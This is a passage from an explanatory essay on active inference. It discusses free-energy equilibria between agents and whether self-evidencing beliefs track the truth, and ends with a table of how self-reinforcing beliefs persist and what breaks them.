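*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) brings these ideas closer to active inference. Its agents minimise a free energy that measures how far the future they expect diverges from the one they prefer. They may differ in how rational they are, and their models of the world may be biased or wrong. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes a free-energy equilibrium as a state in which every agent is minimising its expected free energy, given what the others do.

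In an example with invented numbers, two neighbours can each be warm or curt. Each has a prior preference of 0.9 for a pleasant exchange and 0.1 for an unpleasant one, and neither has anything to learn.

| What the neighbour does | Chance of a pleasant exchange if she is warm | Chance if she is curt | Expected free energy if warm | Expected free energy if curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
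| Curt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.08 | 1.86 |

Since lower free energy is better, each agent does best to match the other. Both being warm and both being curt are therefore equilibria, but the curt one is far worse for both. Hyland and colleagues propose studying cooperation by comparing such equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly, which here would be to both be warm.

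This equilibrium concept applies directly to active-inference agents because it was designed for agents that minimise free energy. But an equilibrium is a condition on policies, so finding one does not show whether agents that learn as they go would reach it or return to it after a disturbance. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* suggests that interactions may tend towards free-energy equilibria under certain conditions. It also warns that there are usually many such equilibria, including some in which a few agents control the rest in ways that harm them.

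### Does self-evidencing track the truth?

The student cannot believe whatever she likes. If her confidence rose to 0.99, her next score would be 0.90, and her confidence would soon return to 0.89. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, use a similar point to defend self-evidencing against the charge that it is only wishful thinking. They accept that active-inference agents are wishful in a neutral sense, since an agent seeks the observations it expects, pleasant or gloomy. They also accept that such an agent does not aim directly at truth. It needs beliefs that fit together and fit its observations, and in principle a whole system of such beliefs could be false. But wishful thinking is "bridled by reality", because someone who expects to be holding a cup of coffee will keep getting prediction errors if there is no coffee.

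Fisher and Hohwy then borrow the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle unless the theory were at least partly true. Similarly, it would be a miracle if someone regularly got coffee by acting on wholly false beliefs about cupboards, cups and coffee beans. They conclude that if an agent keeps succeeding, its model must come to resemble the generative process to some degree.

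Successful predictions support only the parts of a model that they depend on. The stuck bacterium's success at predicting tumbles is no evidence that its model is right about running, and the pessimistic investor's accurate forecasts about cash are no evidence that he is right about shares. Success is strong evidence for a model when a false model would probably have failed, but an agent that chooses its own tests may never choose one that a false model would fail.

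Fisher and Hohwy expect agents to have many biases, which may persist longer than they need to because agents select observations that confirm them. For example, someone may keep making and enjoying coffee with boiling water for years because she wrongly believes that the temperature makes no difference. On their account, a bias lasts until the observations an agent selects contradict it strongly enough. They think such observations gradually correct these errors, but correction may not even start for a belief about an action the agent never takes.

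Agents also change the world they observe, so a model and the world can come to match through changes in either one. Fisher and Hohwy point out that as an agent acts, its surroundings come to carry information about its beliefs and preferences. They imagine people who think that 10 per cent of marriages end in divorce, when the true figure is about half. Acting on this belief does not lower the divorce rate, but it keeps people marrying and sustains the communities that form around marriage. The false belief therefore helps preserve the conditions that let people keep acting on it. The student's belief, by contrast, becomes accurate because she acts on it. The no-miracles argument correctly implies that she is right about her score, but it would be equally correct whether the score was 0.11 or 0.89.

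Reality therefore determines which beliefs can last, while an agent's starting point, choices and luck help determine which of them it ends up with. Discussing the future of the free energy principle, Fisher and Hohwy mention a further reason for caution, which is philosophers' argument that we should expect present theories to be replaced because successful past theories were. Similarly, an agent's long record of success shows that its model has worked where the agent has used it, but not how well it would work elsewhere.

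### What breaks each kind of belief

The table compares the main cases by route.

| Case | Route | What keeps the belief or value stable | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at 0.11 | Changes the world | Rushed work produces the low scores she expects | Forced effort, enough help for long enough, or less decisive choices |
| Mountain car | Changes the world | The engine cancels deviations, and learning is switched off | Lower precision |
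| Bacterium that never runs | Avoids the test | Running looks worse, so it gets no data about running | Information gain, or random or forced trials |
| Fear of spiders | Avoids the test | Running away looks best and teaches nothing | Forced trials |
| Helplessness after an illness | Avoids the test | Trying seems not to be worth the effort | Forced trials, or outside evidence of recovery |
| Rat that collects unwanted food | Repeats itself | Each use adds to the habit's count | Forced use of another policy, or counts that fade towards their starting values |
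| Agent that prefers the kitchen | Repeats itself | Time in the kitchen adds to the preference | A changed environment, while the counts are small |
| Woman who distrusts a test | Explains evidence away | She doubts the test more than her belief | Good results from several independent tests, or lower precision of the belief |
| Group on the simulated Twitter | Selects and recounts evidence | Members read those who agree and treat repeated opinions as new evidence | Dissent from a trusted member, or more connections if the bias is weak |
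| Instructor who criticises | Has a model without the truth | Chance improvements look like effects of criticism | A better model; random praise and criticism help only while they last |

Forced trials help if the agent can learn from the results and keeps what it has learned once it is free to choose. If the student had to take every problem in one set seriously, she would score 0.9 and then stay near 0.89. If she had to take only half of them seriously, she would score 0.5, and her score could then rise or fall.

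Of the remedies in the table, only information gain can come from the agent's own planning, so it depends on the agent's own doubts. It would not help the seller or the instructor, who get plenty of information but do not consider any possibility that would let them interpret it correctly.

Lowering precision has different effects in different cases. It made the mountain car give up its goal, but it would only make the woman who distrusts the test more open to new results, whether good or misleading. It would not by itself make an agent try an action it avoids.

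Outside data helps most when it doesn't depend on the agent's own choices and the agent trusts its source. Newspaper reports of share prices could correct the pessimistic investor without his risking any money, if he believed them. Without such reports, he might not notice even that the environment had changed. If he held cash while the market rose for twenty years, his own returns would not reflect the rise.
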